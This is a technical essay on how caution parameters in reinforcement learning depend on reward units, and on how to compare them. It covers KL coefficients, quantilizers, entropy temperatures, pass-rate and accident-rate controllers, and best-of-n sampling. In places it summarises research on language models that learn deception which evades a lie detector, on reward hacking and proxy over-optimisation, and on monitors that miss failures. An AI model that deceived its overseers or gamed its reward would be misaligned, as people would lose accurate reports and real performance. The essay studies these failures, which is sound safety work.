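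*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) uses the same rule with a target of 0.02 and keeps β between 0.01 and 5. Those bounds are in units of reward per nat. In the example with tenfold rewards, a ceiling of 5 would leave the divergence at 1.40 nats, and the controller could not lower it further.

A controller can target something other than a divergence. Feng and colleagues, who could not recover the teacher's reward scale, adjust the student's coefficient according to the sign of the student's reward. Multiplying that reward by a positive constant doesn't change its sign, but adding a constant can.

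### Learning the temperature in soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic, an algorithm popular in robotics, maximises expected reward plus a temperature α times the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are. The temperature is an amount of reward per nat of entropy. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018) reports that users of the original version had to tune the reward scale for each environment, and that a poor choice could drastically degrade performance. Tuning the reward scale is equivalent to tuning α, because only the ratio of reward to temperature affects the best policy. *DIME* (Celik, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the reward by α, which means choosing reward units in which the temperature is 1.

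Converting α from one task to another would not have been enough. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that the size of the rewards also changes within a task as the agent improves, so a temperature that suits the beginning of training may not suit the end. They instead require a minimum average entropy and let the algorithm learn the temperature:

α′ = α + η·(target entropy − entropy),

where η is a step size. If the policy becomes too predictable, α rises and randomness earns more. The target applies to the average over the states that the agent visits, so the agent can act precisely where one action is clearly best and stay random elsewhere.

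With this change, one group of settings matched the best results of the time on a range of simulated tasks. A real four-legged robot, the Minitaur, learned to walk in about two hours, or roughly 400 attempts. The simulated tasks are better evidence that the settings carry over, since the robot had only one task to learn. Settings that carry over matter for a physical robot like the Minitaur because every extra round of tuning risks damaging it.

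*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) added the same adjustment to the general algorithm. The usual entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions (the separate numbers the agent chooses at each step). *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023) follows this convention for an underwater vehicle. Its agent chooses 18 numbers, so the target is −18, and the reward scale needs no tuning. *SACn* (2025), which adapts soft actor-critic to rewards collected over several steps, also presents a lower bound on entropy as the way to compute the temperature.

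The target can be −1 per dimension because the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative. A distribution with an entropy of −1 nat is as random as a uniform choice from an interval of width 0.37. Soft actor-critic usually squashes each action into the range from −1 to 1, so that interval is 18 per cent of the range. If the actions ran from −100 to 100 instead, the same interval would be only 0.18 per cent of the range, and the agent would act almost deterministically. The entropy target has no reward units, but unlike a KL target it depends on the units of the actions.

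Some designers also vary the target. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the target entropy from −1 to −1.9 per dimension during training. When the agent chooses from a list of actions, the target starts at 89 per cent of the highest possible entropy and falls to 8.9 per cent. With four actions, this is equivalent to letting the KL divergence from a uniform policy grow from 0.15 to 1.26 nats.

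The step size η converts a gap in nats into a change in temperature, so it also has reward units. If rewards are ten times larger, α has to change by ten times as much, which takes ten times as many steps at the same η. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* stores the logarithm of the temperature, so a step of a given size changes α by a fixed percentage. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains an underwater robot to follow pipelines, also uses the logarithm but sets a minimum temperature of 0.018. If the rewards were much smaller, that minimum could keep the robot more random than its target entropy of −1.8.

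### One divergence for models of different sizes

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) compared language models with between 0.6 billion and 405 billion parameters. A fixed KL coefficient gives different divergences at different sizes, which would have made it hard to tell an effect of size from an effect of divergence. They therefore set a target divergence of 0.15 and let a PID controller adjust the coefficient, and the divergence stayed close to the target. A PID controller adds three terms, which are based on the current error, the sum of past errors (the integral), and how fast the error is changing (the derivative).

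The coefficients that produced this result varied a good deal. Five runs used the same 8-billion-parameter model but differed in how many lies the detector caught, and therefore in the model's reward. The median coefficient in these runs ranged from 0.09 to 0.20. Individual values ranged from 0.05, the starting value and the floor, to 7.76. An earlier study of the same oversight method used fixed coefficients, with a default of 0.1.

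Hollinsworth and colleagues also repeated their main runs on Llama models with a fixed coefficient. The divergence varied with model size, as they expected, but the rate of undetected deception was very close to that in the controlled runs. This makes the deception finding more credible and suggests that nothing special happens at 0.15.

The three terms of the controller had multipliers, or gains, of 5, 0.01 and 50. These gains convert nats into a coefficient, so they have reward units. As a rough illustration, if a coefficient of 0.15 gives the target divergence, and the divergence varies with the inverse square of the coefficient, as it does for normally distributed rewards, the proportional term alone would hold the divergence at about 0.18 nats. If the rewards were ten times larger and the gains stayed the same, it would hold the divergence at about 0.35 nats. The integral term would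 remove the excess slowly, since an excess of 0.1 nats adds only 0.001 to the coefficient at each update and a run had only about 430 updates.

Whether 0.15 nats is a small divergence depends on whether it is an average per token or per response. At 0.15 nats per token, a 100-token response is 15 nats from the base policy. The results suggest that the figure is per token. In one run, a judge model classed 74 per cent of the trained model's answers as deceptive, compared with 47 per cent before reinforcement learning. Sorting answers into two groups cannot raise the measured divergence, so these percentages imply a divergence of at least 0.151 nats per response. A target of 0.15 per response would therefore have left no room for any other change in the model's responses. The percentages come from 200 prompts, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

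The agent in *Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026), which answers questions about images and videos, also has a target of 0.15, explicitly per token, and a PID controller keeps the average divergence close to it. When the agent continues learning during use, Zhou measures the divergence from a slowly updated average of the agent's own recent versions. Because this reference moves with the agent, the target doesn't limit the total change. Even so, removing the safeguards pushed the divergence above 0.4, and accuracy collapsed.

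### Target pass rates

When answers simply pass or fail, the designer can choose the pass rate instead of a divergence. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that β has no transparent meaning, whereas a target of 90 per cent means the same thing for every base model. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the best policy multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). With a base pass rate of s and a target of x, this gives

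β = 1 / [ ln( x/(1 − x) ) − ln( s/(1 − s) ) ].

If a pass earned 10 instead, β would be ten times larger and x would stay the same. The results for a 90 per cent target are below.

| Base pass rate | β needed (approx.) | Divergence in nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 90% | infinite | 0 |

The infinite β in the last row means that the agent should copy the base model, which already passes often enough. If the base model passed 95 per cent of the time, the formula would give a negative β, and the agent would have to fail more often than the base model to hit the target. A designer would therefore treat 90 per cent as a minimum.

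Dymetman's complaint about fixed coefficients is sound, because two experiments with the same β but different base models differ in both their starting point and their goal. But a target pass rate does not limit how far the agent may move from the base policy, and it allows the largest departure where the base model is weakest. If the test has a flaw the agent can exploit, a weak model may need that flaw to reach 90 per cent, and the controller will keep lowering β until the model finds it.

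The formula also needs an estimate of s, which the designer can get by testing a sample of the base model's answers. Moderate errors in the estimate do little harm. If the true rate is 10 per cent and the estimate is 7 or 13, the agent passes 93 or 87 per cent of the time. But if the base model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a sample of 100 answers has a 37 per cent chance of containing no correct ones, and then the formula gives no usable β.

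Averaging over problems causes larger errors. Suppose the base model passes half the problems 10 per cent of the time and the other half 90 per cent of the time. The average is 50 per cent, for which the formula gives a β of about 0.45. That raises the two groups to 50 and 99 per cent, an average of only 74 per cent. A designer who computes β once from the average would miss this shortfall, whereas a controller that measures the trained model's pass rate would detect it and lower β further.

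A pass rate doesn't measure variety either. Dymetman trained a toy model that could look back only one symbol to write three-symbol sequences in which the last symbol had to match the first. At β = 0.1, the trained model put 97 per cent of its probability on one of the nine valid sequences. Other policies the model could represent stayed much closer to the base model's mix of valid answers, but had lower pass rates.

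### Target rates of bad outcomes

*Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) introduces controllers that aim at a rate of bad outcomes. After each decision, the designer records a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise. If b is the rate the designer will tolerate and λ the impact coefficient, the update is

λ′ = λ + η·(ℓ − b).

With b = 5 per cent, an accident raises λ by 0.95η and a safe decision lowers it by 0.05η, so the two balance when one decision in twenty ends in an accident. Adding up all the changes over n decisions and rearranging gives

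average loss = b + (final λ − starting λ)/(η·n).

If accidents never happen once λ is above some safe value, then λ can't rise more than one step past that value, and the last term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The argument uses no probabilities, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. *Conformal Decision Theory* tests the approach in simulations of robot navigation, stock trading and manufacturing.

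In the four-action example, suppose "reckless" always causes an accident and the other actions never do. The agent picks "reckless" whenever λ is below 0.33. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.1, it has four accidents before λ is high enough. After a short adjustment, it has exactly one accident in every twenty decisions. With tenfold rewards, the threshold rises to 3.33 and the agent has 36 accidents before its first safe decision, but the later rate is again one in twenty. The target keeps its meaning when the units change, but η and the starting value do not, so the agent has nine times as many accidents at the start. The finite-time guarantee in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) includes both η and the starting value for the same reason.

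The example also shows that the agent has as many accidents as b allows. At λ = 0.4 it would pick "fast" every time and never have an accident, but the controller keeps lowering λ after safe decisions until the next accident. A designer who wants fewer accidents has to set b lower or stop the controller from lowering λ.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) takes its penalty from attainable utility preservation but drops the scaling term, on the grounds that λ is tuned online anyway. A controller that tunes λ can compensate for a constant change in the size of the penalty, but not for a scaling term that varies from state to state.

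### Late, missing and rare feedback

The controller's measurements always reflect an earlier coefficient. In *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, for instance, the agent learns what happened only after a delay. If the report of each accident in the four-action example took 50 decisions to arrive, the agent would have more than 50 accidents before λ was high enough to stop them. The remaining reports would then keep raising λ, past 5, and λ would take almost 1,000 safe decisions to come back down. The average would still approach 5 per cent, but through a long run of accidents followed by a long period in which the agent did mostly nothing.

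A KL controller can drift in a similar way when the agent has nothing to learn. If all rewards are equal, the agent stays at the base policy whatever β is, and Ziegler's rule with K = 0.2 cuts β by 4 per cent at each update. After 100 updates, β is below 2 per cent of its original value. If differences in reward then appear, β barely restrains the agent and takes about another 100 updates to recover. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their floor of 0.05 to prevent this kind of collapse, but the floor adds another number in units of reward.

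Controllers also need a measurable target. KL divergence can be estimated from just the two models' probabilities for sampled responses, but counting bad outcomes requires a person or system that can recognise them. If a monitor catches half of all accidents, a controller set to 5 per cent will settle at a true rate of 10 per cent, while the recorded rate is 5 per cent.

Rare disasters are the worst case for this approach. Suppose the designer will tolerate one disaster in a million decisions, and "reckless" always causes one. With η = 0.1, each safe decision lowers λ by a ten-millionth. An agent that starts at λ = 1 will make about 6.7 million safe decisions while λ falls to 0.33, and then it will pick "reckless". The controller can't detect that λ is nearing this threshold, because each safe decision produces a loss of zero.

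## Comparing one kind of parameter with another

Quantile sizes and KL budgets both limit departures from the base policy without using the units of reward, so a designer can compare a quantile size of 0.3 with a KL budget of 1 nat before seeing any rewards. Comparing either with a KL penalty coefficient of 1 requires the rewards as well. Even with the rewards, which setting is stricter depends on what the designer wants to limit, because one agent can stay closer to the base policy on average than another and still be more likely to cause a disaster.

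### From quantile sizes to nats

A quantilizer that doesn't split an action at its boundary raises the probability of every action it might take by the same factor, 1/q. Its divergence is therefore ln(1/q), so a quantile size of 0.1 corresponds to 2.30 nats and 0.3 to 1.20 nats. If the quantilizer splits an action, that action's probability rises by less and the divergence is lower. In the four-action example, q = 0.2 includes only half of the probability of "fast", so the divergence is 1.26 nats instead of 1.61.

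A quantilizer's KL divergence never exceeds ln(1/q), so an agent with a KL budget of ln(1/q) could always copy the quantilizer. The agent therefore gets at least as much expected reward, but it may behave quite differently. In the four-action example, a quantilizer with q = 0.3 gets an expected reward of 2.33 and picks "reckless" 33 per cent of the time. An agent with the corresponding budget of 1.20 nats gets 2.59 and picks "reckless" 68 per cent of the time.

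*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites an upper bound of ln n − 1 + 1/n on the divergence of best-of-n sampling. The bound is exact if rewards never tie. In the four-action example, which has many ties, best-of-3 has a divergence of 0.39 nats and the bound is 0.43. The bound reaches 2.30 nats at about 26 candidates. Yang and colleagues prove that, for an idealised language model writing very long responses, best-of-n behaves like a KL budget of ln n. By that formula, a budget of 2.30 nats corresponds to n = 10, where the first formula gives a divergence of at most 1.40 nats. The two formulas always differ by less than one nat, so the difference matters for small budgets but not for large ones.

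### Adding coefficients to the comparison

In the four-action example, β = 1 gives a divergence of 0.54 nats and q = 0.3 gives 1.20 nats. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises the divergence for β = 1 to 2.30 nats but doesn't affect the one for q = 0.3, so β = 1 now gives the larger divergence. Increasing the rewards by 74 per cent is enough to reverse the order. If rewards are normally distributed, the β/σ formula gives a rough conversion between the two parameters. For example, q = 0.1 has the same divergence as a β of 0.47 standard deviations of reward.

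Divergence is only one way to judge caution. With the original rewards, four settings compare as follows.

| Setting | Divergence in nats | Probability of "reckless" | Expected side effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| best-of-3 | 0.39 | 27% | 3.06 |
| β = 1 | 0.54 | 43% | 3.68 |
| q = 0.3 | 1.20 | 33% | 4.00 |
| λ = 0.4 | 1.61 | 0% | 3.00 |

The agent with λ = 0.4 departs furthest from the base policy because it always picks "fast", but it never picks "reckless" and has the smallest side effects. A designer who trusts the side-effect measure would call it the most cautious of the four, while one who worries about unmeasured harms would prefer best-of-3.

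### Average and largest departures

Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.1 per cent under the base policy, and a faulty proxy gives it a far higher score than anything else. An agent with a KL budget of one nat may then cause the disaster about 22 per cent of the time. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q = 0.37 and, by the 1/q bound, causes it at most 0.27 per cent of the time.

The difference arises because KL divergence is an average. When the agent causes the disaster, the log-ratio is ln 221, or 5.4. In the other 78 per cent of cases it is about −0.25, because the agent takes ordinary actions slightly less often than the base policy does. The weighted average is one nat. A quantilizer limits the log-ratio of each action separately, so small decreases elsewhere can't offset a large increase in one action.

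The designer would have to cut the KL budget to about 0.001 nats to get the quantilizer's guarantee. In the four-action example, an agent with that budget earns 0.045 more than the base policy, while a quantilizer with q = 0.37 earns 1.09 more.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family of measures that connects these two kinds of limit. The Rényi divergence of order α is

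( 1/(α − 1) ) · ln Σ π(a) · ( π(a)/p(a) )^(α − 1).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios, and as α grows without limit the measure becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. A limit of one nat protects against the disaster to very different degrees:

| One-nat limit applied to | Highest possible probability of the disaster |
| --- | --- |
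| KL divergence | 22% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 4.2% |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio | 0.27% |

Zhang and colleagues show that, under a Rényi limit, the best policy drops every action whose reward is below some threshold t and multiplies the base probability of each remaining action by a factor proportional to (r(a) − t)^(1/(α − 1)). At order α = 2, this factor grows linearly with reward, whereas under a KL limit it grows exponentially. At very high orders, the exponent is almost zero, so all remaining actions get nearly the same factor and the agent is almost a quantilizer.

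The chi-squared divergence is another way to penalise large ratios, and it increases with the Rényi divergence of order 2. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares it with KL divergence in five environments and finds that it often prevents reward hacking better. The comparison uses the best coefficient for each measure, which is necessary because their units differ. For example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 9. Sriraman and Block penalise best-of-n only for probability above M times the base policy's, so a quantilizer with q = 1/M would incur no penalty. They prove that their method's guaranteed win rate doesn't fall as n grows.

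### True, false and meaningless statements

Under Suppes and Zinnes's rule, a statement about caution is meaningful only if changing the units never changes whether it is true. In the verdicts below, the rewards in the four-action example can undergo any positive affine transformation, and side effects can be measured in any unit.

| Statement | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent with q = 0.1 departs further from the base policy than one with q = 0.3. | True | The divergences are 2.30 and 1.20 nats in any units. |
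| An agent with q = 0.3 stays within a KL budget of 1 nat. | False | Its divergence is 1.20 nats. |
| An agent with a KL budget of 1.20 nats picks "reckless" no more often than one with q = 0.3. | False | It does so 68% of the time, against 33%. |
| An agent with β = 1 stays closer to the base policy than one with q = 0.3. | Meaningless | This holds for rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 but not for 0, 10, 20, 30. |
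| An agent whose β is one standard deviation of the base policy's rewards stays closer to the base policy than one with q = 0.3. | True | This β grows with the rewards, so the divergence stays at 0.54 nats. |
| An agent with λ = 0.4 causes smaller side effects than one with q = 0.3. | Meaningless | With tenfold rewards it picks "reckless" every time. |
| β = 1 is a heavier penalty than λ = 0.4. | Meaningless | One is a price per nat and the other a price per unit of side effect. |

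A designer can correct the fourth and sixth statements by giving the units. For example, it is true that with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, an agent with β = 1 stays closer to the base policy than one with q = 0.3. The last statement needs more than units, because nothing determines how many nats are equivalent to one unit of side effect. Pessimism coefficients are similarly hard to compare, since a penalty of 1.2 standard deviations is larger than 0.1 times the variance only when the standard deviation is below 12 units of reward.

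### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit can guarantee little when extreme errors in the proxy reward are not rare enough. They treat the proxy as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, policies exist with arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

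Suppose the base policy's proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², for every x above 1. The reward then exceeds a million once in 10¹² actions. An agent that raises this frequency to once in a thousand adds about 2,000 to its expected proxy reward, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the base policy. If the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could add at most 0.2. The agent can get the same gain with less divergence by choosing even rarer actions, so it has no best policy, however large the KL coefficient.

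If the true reward is light-tailed, its average stays close to the base policy's, because the agent behaves normally 99.9 per cent of the time. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If the actions the agent takes the other 0.1 per cent of the time are harmless, the designer has only wasted the training. But if they are disastrous, the agent has made them a billion times more likely, whereas a quantilizer with the same divergence could make them at most 2 per cent more likely.

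A quantilizer still gains nothing useful from such a proxy. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that, like a quantilizer, samples from all actions whose proxy reward is above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails, the agent's true reward falls back to the base policy's average as the threshold rises, because nearly all the top scores come from large errors. If the errors are independent and light-tailed enough, and the true reward has no upper limit, the agent's true reward keeps rising. Gui and colleagues prove similar results for best-of-n with a bounded true reward. The true reward keeps improving if the errors are normally distributed, plateaus if they have exponential tails, and returns to its starting average if the tails are heavier.

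Kwa and colleagues doubt that training would often find these policies, since many others also score well. They tested two open reward models and found that the scores of an ordinary language model's responses looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model overrated, but found none worth exploiting. Using the best sequence in 1 per cent of responses would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a divergence of 13 nats. A designer can also rule out infinite rewards by clipping them, although a stock-trading agent with clipped profits would have no reason to care about a very large loss.

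However, light tails in a sample are weak evidence that no decline will occur. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, errors with moderately heavy tails caused a decline within 512 candidates, but errors with slightly heavy tails did not, although in theory both eventually cause one. Normally distributed errors can also do harm if they are larger for bad responses than for good ones. Best-of-n then favours the bad responses with the largest errors and can do worse than choosing at random.

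Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in 65 combinations of real reward models and tasks. In six, all of which involved writing code, the top eighth of responses by score were correct less often than average. With one of these reward models, Starling-7B, the best-scoring of 32 programs was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a program chosen at random. The accuracy of the top-ranked responses predicted very well where fewer candidates would help, but the spread of the highest scores predicted it poorly, which makes sense because applying a strictly increasing function to the scores can change their spread without changing which response best-of-n selects.

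Zhang and colleagues used such functions to make rewards heavy-tailed. They raised the size of each proxy reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. A quantilizer would have behaved the same at every power, but a language model trained with a KL coefficient of 1 did not. As its divergence grew, its score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, that score mostly rose and levelled off. The powers also changed the spread of the rewards while the coefficient stayed at 1 throughout, so a weaker effective penalty may explain part of the collapse. The pattern recurred without artificial powers when the researchers trained a model to exploit a reward model with nonsensical token sequences.

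*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the protection for each prompt. It scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, estimates how densely they cluster near the maximum, and moves from a KL penalty towards a chi-squared penalty when the cluster is dense. The method did better than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But the estimate depends on the spacing of the scores. Squaring every response's distance from the maximum keeps the ranking but doubles the method's index of tail heaviness.

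### Over-optimisation curves

Researchers who study over-optimisation usually plot true reward against KL divergence instead of against the coefficient, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In their experiments, a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and smaller models trained on its judgements served as proxies. With d as the square root of the divergence, the large model's score followed

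d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d·(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve, which they chose after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The coefficient would have been a poor choice for the horizontal axis. Best-of-n has no coefficient, and most of the reinforcement learning runs set it to zero, so their divergence depended on how long training lasted. When Gao and colleagues did vary the coefficient, the large model's score depended only on the divergence the agent had reached. Raising the coefficient had the same effect as stopping earlier, although they warn that this may depend on other training settings. Divergence also has the same unit for every proxy, while the coefficient is in units of the proxy's reward.

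*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when win rates replace the large model's score. Correcting for response length changed the win rate at a given divergence, but the win rate still eventually declined.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the hacking threshold as the setting after which true reward declines, and give an algorithm for finding it from samples with known true rewards. True reward under best-of-n can change direction more than once as n grows, although they state that for such methods it changes direction at most once. Suppose responses are good if the proxy ranks them between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01 per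 cent, and bad otherwise. One random response is good 49 per cent of the time, the best of 10 is good 90 per cent of the time, the best of 1,000 only 10 per cent, and the best of 100,000 almost always. Gui and colleagues prove a correct version of the claim, that the best-of-n curve changes direction no more often than the curve of true reward against proxy rank.

When answers are either right or wrong and the proxy's scores for each group are normally distributed, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the decline sets in. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more varied scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at around

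n = exp( (difference in means)² / ( 2·(difference in standard deviations)² ) ).

If the means differ by 1, n is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change n, as it should not for a parameter that depends only on ranks.

The amount of training data also affects how much divergence is useful. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that when true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a KL budget of ε nats can raise the average true reward by at most σ·√(2ε), measured in units of true reward. The data impose a similar limit, with ε replaced by roughly the logarithm of the number of human comparisons relevant to the prompt, so a hundred times as many comparisons justify only about 4.6 more nats of divergence. This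 law closely fitted the results of experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge.

Agents with the same KL divergence can still differ in important ways. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to over-optimise the proxy, and they advise against using divergence to compare different methods. Changes of style can increase divergence without affecting reward, while a small, targeted change can matter a great deal. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward, but that comparison again depends on the units of reward. Neither plot would reveal a disaster that occurs once in 10,000 responses, since it would barely change the average score.

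### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n chooses among n candidates with weights exp(r/t). The temperature t has reward units, but n does not. As t approaches zero, soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n. With a very large n, it behaves like an agent with a KL coefficient of t.

The number of candidates limits the damage when t is on the wrong scale. This table shows how often two agents pick "reckless" as the rewards change size.

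| Rewards | KL coefficient, β = 1 | Soft best-of-3, t = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 12% | 11% |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 43% | 22% |
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | over 99.9% | 27% |

At any temperature, the agent can't pick "reckless" more often than ordinary best-of-3 does, and an action's probability still can't exceed n times its base probability. A designer can therefore set n by the largest acceptable increase in a rare event's probability, without knowing the reward scale, and then use t to make the agent more cautious.

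Aminian and colleagues find that the softer choice reduces over-optimisation most when the proxy is poor. Khalaf and colleagues point out that two parameters are harder to tune than one, and propose setting the number of candidates to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution, so that only the average number has to be tuned. For uniformly distributed rewards, the resulting divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same expected proxy reward. There is no longer a fixed n to cap how much more likely any action can become, but the average number of candidates still limits it.

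Another option is to replace the scores in soft best-of-n with ranks, so that t has no reward units either. Gui and colleagues compared this version with using fewer candidates. On the six combinations where the top-ranked programs were worse than average, both methods raised the share of correct programs by about nine percentage points over best-of-32.

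## Whether one setting can serve every task

Designers would save a good deal of tuning if they could choose one caution parameter and use it everywhere. The results on quantile sizes and KL budgets suggest an argument that they can:

1. The scale of a reward is arbitrary.
2. An agent's caution should not depend on anything arbitrary.
3. The effects of the quantile size q and the KL budget ε do not depend on the reward's scale.
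4. Therefore a designer can fix one value of q or ε and use it for every task.

The third statement is a theorem, but the rest of the argument is weaker. Some rewards have a real unit, and the size of a reward can show how much is at stake. Even if neither were true, the conclusion would not follow, because q and ε also depend on the base policy and on how many decisions the agent makes.

### Rewards with a real unit

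If a trading agent's reward is its profit in dollars, a β of $100 per nat has a definite meaning. A designer can reuse it on another task that pays in dollars, or convert it to euros. β also has the same effect on every task where the reward is 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, since it multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β).

Rewards learned from people's comparisons seem to have a unit too. In the Bradley–Terry model, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the odds that a judge prefers one answer to another are e raised to the difference between their rewards. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 therefore always has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred.

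This gives β a meaning that a designer can express without any reward numbers. For two answers a and b to the same prompt, the best policy under a KL coefficient satisfies

π(a)/π(b) = ( p(a)/p(b) ) · ( odds that people prefer a to b )^(1/β).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains towards the same policy, so the formula also applies to its β. Suppose people prefer a to b 60 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1.5. At β = 1, the agent's odds of choosing a over b are 1.5 times those of the base policy. At β = 0.1, they are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times those of the base policy.

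A 60 per cent preference for a depends on both how much better people find it and how randomly they choose. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes the randomness explicit by adding an error with scale τ to each judge's opinion of each answer. The odds of a preference then depend only on the difference in quality divided by τ, and so does the reward that a model learns from those preferences. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere pointed out that coefficients in models of consumer choice likewise combine people's tastes with a scale that shrinks as their choices get noisier. Researchers therefore can't directly compare coefficients from different datasets.

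If judges with the same tastes chose with twice as much noise, their 60 per cent preference would fall to 55 per cent, and the factor at β = 0.1 would fall from 58 to 7.6. Doubling the noise halves the rewards, which in the four-action example lowers the probability of "reckless" at β = 1 from 43 to 24 per cent. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) describes DPO's β as the KL coefficient divided by the judges' noise, which the usual formula sets to 1 by convention.

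Noisy judges do not by themselves justify a more cautious agent, because noise in individual choices is not the same as doubt about the reward. With enough comparisons, a designer can measure a 55 per cent preference as precisely as a 60 per cent one, but the agent will still be more cautious in the 55 per cent case.

Studies of human choice give reasons to expect such differences in scale. *How Simple Hypothetical-Choice Experiments Can Be Utilized* compares two sets of choices about escape routes in emergencies. The coefficients from the hypothetical choices were generally larger, possibly because people chose less randomly. The paper notes that the scale cannot be estimated separately from the coefficients using a single dataset. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) describes an environmental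 survey in which labeling the options did not significantly change people's tastes once the researchers allowed for differences in scale.

Economists address this by comparing ratios of coefficients. *The use of discrete choice experiments to inform health workforce policy* recommends converting coefficients to amounts such as willingness to pay before comparing studies. Suppose a nurse's choices between jobs give a coefficient of −1 for a remote posting and 0.2 for each extra $1,000 of salary. The nurse would need an extra $5,000 in salary to accept the posting. Doubling the noise halves both coefficients but leaves the $5,000 unchanged. A designer who included small payments in the comparisons could likewise express a learned reward in dollars.

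*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares datasets for DPO by training each model with the same settings, including β, on all of them. This keeps the comparison simple, but if one dataset's judges were noisier, the same β would hold the model closer to its starting point, and some of the difference in results could come from the noise. Dividing rewards by their spread would cancel the noise scale, but *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such steps as additional conventions and calls how to choose a temperature in a principled way an open problem.

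The formula for β also describes the best policy, which training may not reach. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter model with DPO at several values of β and one learning rate. A smaller β should in theory allow a larger divergence, and the divergence did rise from 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at 0.002. But it was close to zero at the smallest values, because β also multiplies the size of each training step, so a tiny β hardly changes the model. Kruzhilov also found that runs with nearly identical loss curves could differ several-fold in divergence, so a designer has to measure the divergence directly.

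Reward scales are not arbitrary when rewards are measured in dollars or pass rates, so a designer can reuse β without switching to q or ε. They are closer to arbitrary when rewards are learned from preferences, because the apparent unit changes with the people who supplied the preferences.

### When the size of the reward shows what is at stake

An agent's caution should not depend on whether its designer counts rewards in points or thousands of points. But a change in stakes can alter the numbers in the same way as a change of units. Suppose the rewards in the four-action example shrink to 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The agent should behave as before if the designer has switched to a larger unit, but it should probably stay near the base policy if there is now almost nothing to gain.

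A quantilizer with q = 0.3 responds to both cases as if the units had changed, so it takes the same risks as before to earn 0.0013 more than the base policy. An agent with β = 1 responds to both as if the stakes had changed, so it picks "reckless" 10.02 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the base policy.

Carey's guarantees make it possible to work out when the quantilizer's risk is worth taking. Suppose again that the part of the true reward that the proxy leaves out is at most b, and averages at least −k under the base policy. An agent that imitates the base policy is guaranteed the base policy's average proxy reward minus k. Subtracting this from the quantilizer's guarantee shows that quantilizing has the better guarantee only if it raises the expected proxy reward by more than

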